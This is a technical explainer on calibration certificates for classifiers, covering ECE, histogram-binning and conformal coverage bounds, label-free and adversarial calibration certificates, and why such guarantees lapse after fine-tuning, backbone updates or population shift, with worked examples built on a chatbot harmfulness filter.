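# Calibration certificates for machine-learning classifiers, and when they fail after the model is adapted

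## What calibration means and what can change after it is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as e-mails into spam and not spam, patients into high and low risk, or chatbot requests into harmful and harmless. Most classifiers compute a number for each input, called the score, and many present it as a probability. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. If a classifier gives 0.8 to each of a thousand inputs, about 800 of them should be positive, meaning that they belong to the class the classifier is meant to detect. A calibration certificate is stronger than such a check because it gives a proved limit on how far the classifier's probabilities or error rates can be off, along with a stated chance that the limit fails. The proof covers one fixed classifier and one population of inputs, but developers often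 retrain and replace their models, and populations shift on their own. Determining how useful an old certificate remains after such a change requires both mathematics and experiments.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

In this invented example, a filter scores messages to a chatbot for harmfulness. Someone has labelled 100 messages by hand and found 36 harmful and 64 harmless. To keep the arithmetic short, the filter gives only three different scores.

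| Score | Messages | Harmful | Observed share harmful | Gap | Share of all messages × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The operator turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold and treating every input at or above it as positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags 50 messages, 26 of them harmful and 24 harmless. Its true-positive rate is 26 out of 36, or 72%, and its false-positive rate is 24 out of 64, or 37.5%. These two rates are the filter's operating point. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the true-positive rate to 39% and the false-positive rate to 9%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, rises from 66% to 72%, although the filter now misses most of the harmful messages. A filter that flagged nothing would still be 64% accurate on these messages.

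AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate the two classes without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half; *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives the formal definition. Pairing each of the 36 harmful messages with each of the 64 harmless ones gives 2,304 pairs. The harmful message scores higher in 1,292 pairs and the two tie in 700, so the AUROC is (1,292 + 350) / 2,304, or about 0.71. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

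### Expected calibration error

The table above is a reliability table, and each of its rows is a bin. Real scores take many values, so an analyst groups them into intervals and works with the average score in each. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed frequency, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (inputs in bin / all inputs) × |observed share − average score|

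For the filter, this comes to 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.12. Its probabilities are off by 12 percentage points on average, too low in the lowest bin and too high in the upper two.

The ECE depends on how the scores are binned. If all 100 messages go into a single bin, the average score is 0.38 and the observed share is 0.36, so the ECE drops to 0.02 because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) prefer the name "estimated calibration error", partly because any such number is an estimate from a finite sample. They also point out that a classifier can reach an ECE of zero by giving every input the overall share of positives as its score. A filter that scored every message 0.36 would be perfectly calibrated on this set but useless, because it would not distinguish between messages.

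ECE also has more than one version. The one in the table compares the predicted probability of the positive class with how often that class occurs. Work on classifiers with many classes usually compares the probability of the predicted class, called its confidence, with how often the prediction is right. On a toy set of 30 inputs in three classes, Silva Filho and colleagues get an ECE of 0.187 when they check the probabilities for one class and 0.212 when they check confidence. An ECE figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version and which bins were used.

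### Ranking, calibration and error rates come apart

Good ranking, calibrated probabilities and a known error rate at a threshold are separate properties, and a classifier can have one without the others. Suppose the filter's developers correct its scores to match the shares observed in the same messages, so that 0.1 becomes 0.2, 0.5 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.7. The ECE on these messages falls to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.71 because the correction kept the order of the scores. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC is the average of comparisons between a positive and a negative, and the rescaling doesn't change the result of any comparison.

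However, if the operator leaves the threshold at 0.5, improving the calibration moves the filter to an operating point that nobody chose. The filter now flags 20 messages instead of 50. Its false-positive rate falls from 37.5% to 9%, and the number of harmful messages that get through rises from 10 to 22.

Conversely, a threshold can have a well-measured false-positive rate even if the scores behind it are meaningless as probabilities. If the original scores are squared, giving 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, and the threshold is squared too, the filter flags exactly the same messages as it did originally. Its error rates are therefore still known, but its ECE worsens to 0.16.

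*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

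Two models with good overall calibration can also have very different error rates at the same threshold. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five models to data on 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. Their logistic regression and their neural network both had an AUROC of 0.84 and good calibration curves. At a threshold of 0.02, chosen low because a missed clot can kill, the logistic regression had a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 69%. The neural network had a true-positive rate of 82% and a false-positive rate of 25%. The models disagreed about patients whose risk was close to the threshold, and a calibration curve over the whole range shows little of that disagreement. The researchers computed these rates on the same patients they had used to fit the models, so the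 rates are probably better than they would be on new patients, but the difference between the two models is far too large for that alone to explain.

### History

The idea of calibration is older than machine learning and comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. In 1950 Brier proposed a way of scoring probability forecasts under which forecasters do best, on average, by giving the true probability. The statistician Philip Dawid later described a well-calibrated forecaster as one for whom, in the long run, events given a 30% probability, for example, happen 30% of the time. John Platt introduced Platt scaling in 1999 to calibrate support vector machines, which are classifiers whose raw outputs are distances. It fits an S-shaped curve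 that turns those distances into probabilities. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the large neural networks of the day were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number fitted on held-out examples. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any predicted class.

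### A measurement and a certificate

That 1.26% is a measurement of one network on 10,000 test images sorted into 15 bins, and Guo and colleagues give no bound for it. They also assume that the training, validation and test images come from the same distribution. An ECE reported with a new model is likewise a measurement on particular test data, without a bound.

A certificate consists of a bound, a probability that the bound fails, and the assumptions its proof requires. At the threshold of 0.9, the filter flagged 6 of 64 harmless messages, a measured false-positive rate of 9.4%. This measurement supports a certificate if the operator fixed the threshold before seeing these messages, and if the 64 are independent random draws from all the harmless messages the filter will receive. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, then gives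 a margin of √(ln 20 / (2 × 64)), or 15.3 percentage points, at a failure probability of 5%. The certificate is that, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the labelled messages, the filter's true false-positive rate is at most 24.7%.

This is much weaker than "9.4%" because there are only 64 examples. With 6,400, the margin would be 1.5 points. Sharper inequalities would tighten both figures. The 5% covers only the chance of an unlucky draw of labelled messages, not the chance that the assumptions are false. More data from the old population or the old filter would not change that.

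Some certificates bound the calibration error itself, others bound a false-positive rate, as here, and others bound coverage, the share of inputs whose true label is in the set of candidate labels that the classifier outputs. All of them use a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training, and assume some relationship between that set and future inputs. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples together with future ones would not change their joint distribution.

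### What can change afterwards

The most direct way to break that link is to alter the classifier itself. Fine-tuning does this by training an already trained model further on new examples, usually to fit it to a new task or correct its behaviour. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A large language model has billions of weights, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B has only a few columns and A has the same number of rows. This number is called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it can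 cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights.

A small adapter can make a large difference to the scores. The product BA has the same dimensions as W and can alter every entry. Its rank restricts its form but not how large its entries can be. The probabilities can also change while accuracy stays the same. For example, doubling a network's raw outputs, which is temperature scaling in reverse, raises its confidence without changing any predicted class. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) state that their coverage certificate rests on a threshold computed from one particular model's scores, and that the threshold no longer carries a guarantee when fine-tuning changes how the model scores inputs. Coverage may still be adequate with this stale threshold, but the old proof gives no reason to expect it.

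A classifier's scores can also change when its own weights do not. Many safety filters are probes, small classifiers that read the internal states of a large language model, called the backbone. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers train a probe on the states of version t of the backbone and keep using it with version t+1. The same text can then get a different score, because the new backbone can produce a different internal state for it. A linear probe computes w·z + b from an internal state z, so if the update shifts z by ε, the result shifts by w·ε. If that shift is the same for every text, the ranking of texts stays the same and only the calibration and error rates change. If it varies between texts, the ranking can change too. Sahoo and colleagues simulated updates by adding artificial noise to the states,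 so their results do not show how large the shift is when a developer releases a real new version.

Finally, the inputs can change while the whole system stays fixed. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model developed where a disease is common and used where it is rare, which may then overestimate risk for everyone. Suppose the corrected filter, with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, is used on a population with half as many harmful messages but otherwise the same make-up. The bins now hold 5, 6 and 7 harmful messages beside the same 40, 18 and 6 harmless ones. The observed shares drop to 0.11, 0.25 and 0.54, and the ECE rises from zero back to 0.12. The AUROC and the false-positive rate at any threshold stay the same, because neither depends on how common harmful messages are. This change would therefore invalidate a certificate for the probabilities but not one for the false-positive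 rate. If the harmless messages also changed, say because users began writing in another language, the certificate for the false-positive rate might no longer hold either.

The remedy depends on which of these changes occurred. After fine-tuning or a new backbone, the developers can run the old calibration set through the new system and compute a fresh certificate, as long as the population is the same and nobody has since used those examples for training. If the population has changed, the old labeled examples no longer represent the inputs the system receives, and someone has to collect new ones. In practice, the model and the population often change together, since a common reason to fine-tune a model is to handle new kinds of input. Shihab and colleagues therefore split the loss of coverage into the parts due to the changed model and the changed task.

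## Proofs about a classifier's probabilities

The filter's corrected scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 equal the shares of harmful messages among the 100 messages used to calculate them, but the shares among future messages may differ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference, with some chance that the bound fails. If the developers accept a 10% chance of failure and divide it equally among the three scores, the margin is 0.20 for the lowest score, based on 50 messages, 0.26 for the middle score, based on 30, and 0.32 for the highest, based on 20. The true share of harmful messages at a score of 0.7 could therefore be anywhere between 0.38 and 1. These bounds are a small certificate, and histogram binning extends the same calculation to classifiers with many different scores.

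### Histogram binning

Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan introduced histogram binning in 2001. It turns a classifier's scores into probabilities in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the n examples of the calibration set and sort them by score.
2. Cut the sorted list into B groups of equal size. The scores at the cuts become the boundaries of B bins.
3. Compute the share of positives in each bin.
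4. For a new input, find the bin that its score falls into and output that bin's share as the probability.

The result is a new classifier with at most B different outputs. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved a bound for a version that leaves the examples on the boundaries out of the shares. With probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the calibration set, every output is within ε of the true share of positives among the inputs that receive it, where

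ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

and ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. With 10 bins and a failure probability of 10%, ln(2B/α) is ln 200, or about 5.3. A calibration set of 10,000 leaves at least 999 examples in each bin, so ε = √(5.3/1,998), or 0.051. With 1,000 examples there are at least 99 in each bin, and ε is 0.164. An output of 0.30 would then mean a true share between 0.25 and 0.35 in the first case, and between 0.14 and 0.46 in the second.

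The error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. Lowering the failure probability takes far fewer additional examples. With 10,000 examples, going from 10% to 1% raises ε only from 0.051 to 0.062.

Most of the proof is short. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed share in a bin of m calibration examples is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2mε²). The probability that this happens in at least one of B bins is at most B times that bound, or 2B·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to α and solving for ε gives the formula, with m = ⌊n/B⌋ − 1.

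Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, but histogram binning uses the same examples to place the boundaries and to compute the shares. In *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas avoided this problem by splitting the calibration set, using one part to place the boundaries and the other to compute the shares. Gupta and Ramdas later showed that the split is unnecessary. Given the boundary scores, the examples strictly between two boundaries have the same distribution as independent draws from that part of the population, so leaving out the B − 1 examples on the boundaries is enough. Keeping them in, as Zadrozny and Elkan did, adds 1/⌊n/B⌋ to the bound, which is 0.001 with 10,000 examples and 0.01 with 1,000.

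Splitting the calibration set increases the number of examples needed. Suppose a developer wants the error to be at most 0.1 with 90% probability, where both the calibration set and the new input are random. With 10 bins, the earlier bound requires about 17,500 calibration examples and the newer one about 1,500. On a data set of credit-card defaults, Gupta and Ramdas found that the split method reached this target with 1,000 examples and the unsplit method with 500. The newer bound requires three times as many as the unsplit method needed here because it has to hold for every possible population, including very difficult ones.

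That target is weaker than a bound on every bin. Gupta and Ramdas give the example of a classifier that outputs 0.2 for 90% of inputs and 0.8 for the other 10%, when the true shares of positives are 0.3 and 0.6. Its ECE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. The error is 0.1 for nine inputs in ten, but the high scores, which are usually the ones an operator acts on, are off by 0.2. A certificate for every bin would need a bound of at least 0.2. That bound would also hold for the ECE, since an average can't exceed the largest error in it.

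The developer has to choose the number of bins. With a single bin, 150 examples are enough for an error of 0.1, but every input gets the same probability. More bins preserve more of the original ranking but leave fewer examples in each bin. For a failure probability of 10%, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins with 1,000 examples (error below 0.12), 10 with 5,000 (below 0.08) and 22 with 20,000 (below 0.06).

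Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin to all bins with the same number of examples. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound that uses the observed variance in each bin, which gives a smaller margin where positives are rare. With 10 bins fixed in advance and 1,000 examples in each, the margin is 0.032 for a bin where 2% of the examples are positive and 0.071 for one where 50% are. Because the ordinary bound assumes a sample size chosen beforehand, Gupta and colleagues also prove a version for operators who keep adding labelled examples until the margin is small enough.

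These bounds hold for a population of any shape, however good or bad the original scores are. If the scores are useless, all the bins end up with similar shares, and the certificate is still correct. But like the certificate for the filter's false-positive rate, the theorem requires independent draws from one population and a classifier fixed in advance. The formula also assumes that no two inputs have exactly the same score, but a little randomization removes this requirement.

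### The limit on continuous outputs

Binning discards the differences between scores in the same bin, so a developer might prefer Platt scaling or temperature scaling, which keep them. Gupta and colleagues proved that these methods cannot have a guarantee of the same kind, however large the calibration set is. Their theorem covers every one-to-one calibrator, meaning one that always maps different scores to different probabilities.

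The proof uses confidence intervals. A one-to-one calibrator only relabels the scores, so inputs with the same calibrated probability h are exactly those that had the same original score. If h were within ε of the true share of positives among them, the range from h − ε to h + ε would be a valid confidence interval for that share. But when scores are continuous, the calibration set has at most one label for any given score. That is not enough to distinguish a population in which every input has a 50% chance of being positive from one in which half the scores, scattered finely over the whole range, always belong to positives and the other half never do. An interval that is valid for both populations has to be wide.

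Gupta and colleagues show that for some population the average width is at least 0.5 − α, so 2ε ≥ 0.5 − α. When the failure probability α is 10%, no proof that covers all populations can bring ε below 0.2, regardless of the number of examples.

A proof of low error for Platt scaling or temperature scaling therefore has to assume something about the population, for example that the true share changes smoothly with the score. These methods can still work well in practice, as Guo and colleagues' result with temperature scaling shows. The theorem is about classifiers with two classes. Gupta and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that it extends to every calibrator with a fixed set of parameters and a continuous output. The limit does not apply to prediction sets, for which conformal methods can certify coverage with any score.

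A developer can combine the two approaches by fitting Platt scaling on one set of labelled examples and binning its output on another. Gupta and Ramdas did this in their credit experiment. The binning theorem then applies in full, because it holds for any score fixed beforehand.

### Errors in the binned ECE

Analysts compute most published ECE figures by binning a classifier's scores, but the classifier itself still outputs the original, continuous scores. Gupta and colleagues cite Kumar, Liang and Ma's *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) for a proof that this method understates the classifier's calibration error.

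This happens because errors within a bin cancel, as they did when all the filter's messages went into a single bin. They can cancel in a narrow bin too. Suppose half the inputs in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 score 0.45 and are positive 60% of the time, and the other half score 0.55 and are positive 40% of the time. The average score and the observed share are both 0.5, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every probability in it is off by 0.15.

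Narrower bins leave less room for cancellation, but they contain fewer examples, so sampling noise pushes the estimate up. In a perfectly calibrated bin of 100 inputs that all score 0.5, the observed share misses 0.5 by about 0.04 on average, and the ECE counts this as miscalibration. A reported ECE can therefore be too low or too high, and readers cannot tell which from the figure alone. Histogram binning avoids cancellation because its bins are part of the classifier. All inputs in a bin receive the same probability, so averaging does not hide any differences between their predictions.

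### Upper bounds for continuous scores

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) bounds the calibration error of a two-class classifier without binning its output. The calibration function is the curve that gives the true share of positives at each score. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, this curve is the diagonal, and the calibration error is the average vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal. Estimating that distance from data requires some assumption about the curve, and earlier work cited in the paper showed that continuity is not enough.

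Their first method assumes a known limit V on how much the curve rises and falls in total. If a higher score never means a lower share of positives, the curve only rises, from 0 at the lowest to 1 at the highest, and V is 1. The analyst fits a step-shaped curve to one part of the labelled data and measures the average distance between the scores and this curve on another part. The upper bound is that distance plus allowances for sampling error and for the difference between the fitted curve and the true one. The assumption is plausible for a trained classifier that ranks reasonably well, but no finite data set can confirm it.

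The second method changes the classifier so that the assumption becomes true. The classifier replaces each score with a random value close to it before reporting it. This averages the calibration function over neighbouring scores, which limits the slope of the new curve to at most 1/(2h), where h is the typical size of the perturbation. For h = 1/64 the limit is 32, which still allows a steep curve but is enough to bound the error of a smoothed estimate. In tests on film reviews, spam and small photographs, perturbing by 1/64 barely lowered AUROC once the researchers had adjusted the training to allow for it. The certificate then applies to the perturbed classifier, which can give the same input slightly different scores on different runs.

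Both methods need a great deal of data. With the second, Ciosek and colleagues estimate the calibration error to within about 0.02 using about 10 million labelled examples. By its formula, histogram binning with 10 bins needs about 66,000 for ε = 0.02 and a 10% failure probability. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is a fair indication of how much more data is needed to keep a continuous score. In theory, halving the uncertainty takes sixteen times as much data with the first method, eight times with the second and four times with binning.

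The researchers also tested both methods, and an ordinary binned ECE, on four artificial calibration functions whose true error they knew. On three of them, the binned ECE was very accurate and needed far less data than a certificate. On the fourth, its estimation error stayed large however many examples they added. An analyst with real data doesn't know the true calibration function, and so can't tell whether the binned ECE is accurate.

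### Lower bounds without labels

All these bounds depend on labels, which often arrive late or not at all once a classifier is in use. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, shows what can be proved about calibration from a predictor's answers alone. The method applies to predictors that answer several related questions about one input, such as a language model that gives the probability that a customer's message is a refund request and, separately, the probability that it is not. If such answers contradict each other on average, they cannot all be calibrated.

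Suppose the predictor always gives probability 0.8 to "A" and 0.8 to "not A". Nobody knows how often A is true, but the share of cases where A is true and the share where it is false must add up to 1.

| True share of A | Error of the 0.8 for "A" | Error of the 0.8 for "not A" | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

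The average error is at least 0.3 whatever the truth is. The answers do not show which of the two probabilities is wrong, since either could be perfectly calibrated if all the error were in the other.

Kato derives such bounds from betting, treating each answer as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. If two statements, exactly one of which is true, each get the answer 0.8, someone who sells both tickets collects 1.6 and pays out 1, for a certain profit of 0.6, or 0.3 per ticket. Kato proves that when the answers take finitely many values, the largest average profit a bettor can guarantee without knowing any outcome equals the smallest calibration error compatible with the answers. A method that uses only the answers therefore cannot prove that the calibration error is any larger than this.

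A predictor that gives "A" 0.9 and "not A" 0.1 on every input is coherent. If A is true half the time, both answers are off by 0.4, and no coherence check will detect the error. A bound of zero therefore means only that the answers do not prove miscalibration.

A predictor can contradict itself on individual inputs and still be calibrated. Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 1 on the half of inputs where A is true and 0 on the rest, but gives "not A" 0.5 every time. The two probabilities add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1. The answers for "A" are calibrated because they are always right, and those for "not A" are calibrated because it is true half the time. An audit that reported the average size of the contradictions as a calibration error would be wrong here. In another of Kato's examples, such an audit would report 3/16 when the answers can prove an error of only 1/16. Calibration error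 in that example is measured by comparing each probability with how often the statement is true when the predictor gives it that probability.

The exact bound can also change sharply when the answers barely change. If the 0.5 in the example becomes 0.499 where "A" got 0 and 0.501 where it got 1, the bound jumps from zero to just over 0.25. The answer 0.499 now occurs only with a 0 for "A", so the contradictions on those inputs can no longer cancel against others. Rounding the answers to two decimals brings the bound back to zero. To avoid such jumps, Kato allows only bets whose size changes gradually with the price. The resulting bound is smaller but changes smoothly with the answers, and it is still above zero whenever the exact bound is.

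Kato tested the method on four predictors, including a commercial decision model and the language model Qwen3.5-4B, and on two collections of texts sorted by topic. For each news article in the smaller collection, the predictors chose among four topics and also gave separate probabilities that the article did and did not belong to each one. Kato preregistered the analysis, and dropped one of the eight combinations of predictor and collection because it failed a criterion in the pilot study. The other seven produced positive lower bounds on the error, from 0.029 to 0.194, with a joint failure probability of 5%. The bounds first rose above zero after 170 to 1,580 inputs, and came to between about half and nine tenths of the error Kato estimated with labels. A simpler audit that used only average answers did about as well, so most of the provable error in these predictors was of the simple kind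 shown in the table.

A test without labels is attractive after fine-tuning because developers can run it immediately, and a positive bound would prove that the new version is miscalibrated on that set of questions. But the bound requires logically related questions, so a filter that gives each message one harmfulness score can never fail the test. The bound also does not change if the true labels change while the model's answers stay the same.

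### Certificates for perturbed inputs

Small, deliberate changes to an input can damage calibration without changing the predicted class. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on a network trained to recognise ImageNet photographs. Tiny changes to the pixels raised its ECE from 3.7% to 47.2% but left every prediction the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

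To limit such damage, Emde and colleagues begin with Gaussian smoothing, an existing technique that adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies them and combines the results. It gives each input a radius within which the predicted class cannot change, and a range within which the confidence must stay. They use these ranges to compute the worst possible Brier score, here the mean squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction or 0 for a wrong one. In the worst case, every correct prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong prediction has the highest. Suppose a classifier makes one correct prediction with confidence 0.9 and range 0.8 to 0.95, and one wrong prediction with confidence 0.6 and range 0.5 to 0.75. Its Brier score is (0.1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.185, and no perturbation within the radius can raise it above (0.2² + 0.75²)/2 ≈ 0.301.

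The worst ECE is harder to find, because a change in confidence can also move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for it with a numerical optimizer, which may miss the true maximum, so they call the result an approximate certificate. For CIFAR-10 models trained in the standard way to resist attacks, the worst ECE they found was 11% at a radius of 0.05 and 56% at a radius of 1. Unlike the histogram binning bound, both this result and the Brier bound describe a particular set of test images and include no margin for new ones.

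In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) propose a bound that works without smoothing and applies to each bin of a classifier's confidence. They add the observed gap between confidence and accuracy in the bin, a Hoeffding margin, and the largest change in confidence that a perturbation can cause. They calculate the last term by multiplying the perturbation radius by the steepest slope of the confidence at any calibration example in the bin. With an observed gap of 0.05, 200 examples, a failure probability of 5%, a steepest slope of 1 and a radius of 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.096 + 0.1, or about 0.25.

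This is not a strict proof. The slope at an example only approximates the slopes around it, as the researchers acknowledge. They also rely on the Hoeffding margin to cover changes in accuracy under attack, but Hoeffding's inequality bounds random sampling error, not the number of predictions an attacker can flip.

The test results therefore matter more than they would for a theorem. Across eight sets of medical images and three sizes of vision transformer, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins. But it was loose, differing from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average for the two smaller transformers. Fillioux and colleagues also used three sets in which the test images differ from the earlier ones. On these, with an older type of network, ResNet-18, the bound held in 23% to 57% of bins, down from at least 95%.

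Both methods change the inputs and keep the classifier fixed. The radius limits the distance between the original image and the altered one, not the size of a change in the weights. Emde and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models to resist attacks on calibration, which lowered the worst ECE at radius 1 from 56% to 47%. They computed new bounds for each fine-tuned model instead of reusing the old ones.

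### Single inputs, subgroups and other models

A certified probability describes a group of inputs. Suppose a binned filter outputs 0.4 for a group of messages, a fifth of which are in Spanish. If 80% of the Spanish messages and 30% of the others are harmful, then 40% of the group is harmful (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4). The certificate is correct, but the probability is too low for the Spanish messages and too high for the others.

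An operator who has recorded the language of each calibration example can certify the Spanish messages separately, but with far less data. If Spanish messages make up 500 of 10,000 examples, each of 10 bins holds about 50 of them, and ε rises from 0.051 to 0.23. The operator cannot do this calculation for a group that nobody has recorded. Dividing the population further eventually leads to single inputs, where the limit on continuous scores applies again. Without assumptions about the population, no amount of calibration data gives a reliably narrow interval for the probability that one particular message is harmful.

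The groups depend on the classifier, because a bin consists of the inputs that a particular model scores between two boundaries. Fine-tuning can change which inputs fall between those boundaries, and the theorem does not relate the new group's share of positives to the share the developers computed for the old group.

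## Proofs about prediction sets and alarm thresholds

When a classifier's outputs are continuous, developers can still certify the coverage of its prediction sets and its false-positive rate at an alarm threshold. The proofs for both use only the order of the scores in the calibration set, so they hold even if the scores are meaningless as probabilities.

### Split conformal prediction

The coverage theorem goes back to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the theorem's most widely used form, split conformal prediction. Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into four topics, and its developers want 90% coverage. They have a calibration set of 200 articles.

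1. The developers choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a label fits an input badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the label.
2. They compute this number for the true topic of each of the 200 articles.
3. They sort the 200 numbers and take the 181st smallest as the threshold, also known as the calibration quantile. With n examples and an allowed miss rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 201 × 0.9 is 180.9.
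4. For a new article, the classifier outputs every topic whose nonconformity score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every topic with a probability of at least 0.15. An article with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 gets one topic. One with 0.45, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.05 gets two, and one with 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 gets all four.

For the proof, suppose someone also computes the nonconformity score of the new article's true topic. The set contains the true topic exactly when this score is at or below the threshold. If the new article is exchangeable with the calibration articles, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201 among all the scores. It is at or below the threshold when its rank is 181 or lower, which has probability 181/201, or 90.05%. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target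 by at most 1/(n + 1).

The proof does not use Hoeffding's inequality or any other approximation. It requires the examples to be exchangeable, but not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls exchangeability the fundamental property. The classifier and the nonconformity score must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set. Nine calibration examples are enough for a 90% target, with the largest of their nine scores as the threshold. With fewer, the method has to output every label.

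A bad classifier produces large prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the nonconformity scores are random noise, each set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage. The choice of score also affects how coverage varies across subgroups. Using 1 minus the label's probability gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets instead add up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. This tends to spread the errors more evenly, but with either score the theorem guarantees only the overall coverage.

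### Coverage with one calibration set

The 90.05% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new articles. A developer has one calibration set and one threshold, and the coverage with that threshold can be higher or lower. For independent draws and continuous scores, Angelopoulos and Bates give its exact distribution, a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 200 examples and a 90% target, the parameters are 181 and 20. The standard deviation is

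√( 181 × 20 / (201² × 202) ) = 0.021

or about 2 percentage points. Around two thirds of calibration sets therefore give coverage between 88% and 92%, and 47% of them give less than 90%. With 1,000 examples the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points.

A developer who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage has to use a higher threshold. With 200 examples, the 188th smallest number is high enough, because coverage falls below 90% for 3.2% of calibration sets, compared with 5.7% for the 187th. The higher threshold makes the prediction sets larger and raises average coverage to 93.5%.

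Overlooking this difference can make a certificate look stronger than it is. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, asks a language model each question several times and takes the most frequent answer. A person checks these answers for 50 to 100 questions, and the "reliability level" is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number of questions. Mouzouni presents this level as a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer will be right. But the conformal theorem covers a target chosen in advance, and this target is computed from the calibration results. The level is below the true rate on average, but it can exceed the true rate for a particular calibration set. If a system's most frequent answer is right 90% of the time, 43% of calibration sets of 50 questions would give it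 a level above 90%.

### Classes, groups and single inputs

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all inputs. If 5% of messages are harmful, a filter that outputs the set "harmless" for every message has 95% coverage, although its set is wrong for every harmful message.

Developers can certify each class by computing a separate threshold from the examples of that class. A new message's set then contains each label, "harmful" or "harmless", that passes the threshold for its class. But 200 random messages include only about 10 harmful ones. With 10 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the 10 examples' scores, and the standard deviation of the coverage is 8 percentage points.

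The same approach works for groups, such as languages or age bands, if the operator knows which group each new input belongs to. Without this approach, errors can concentrate in one group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which overall coverage is exactly 90% because the sets always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never do for the other 10%.

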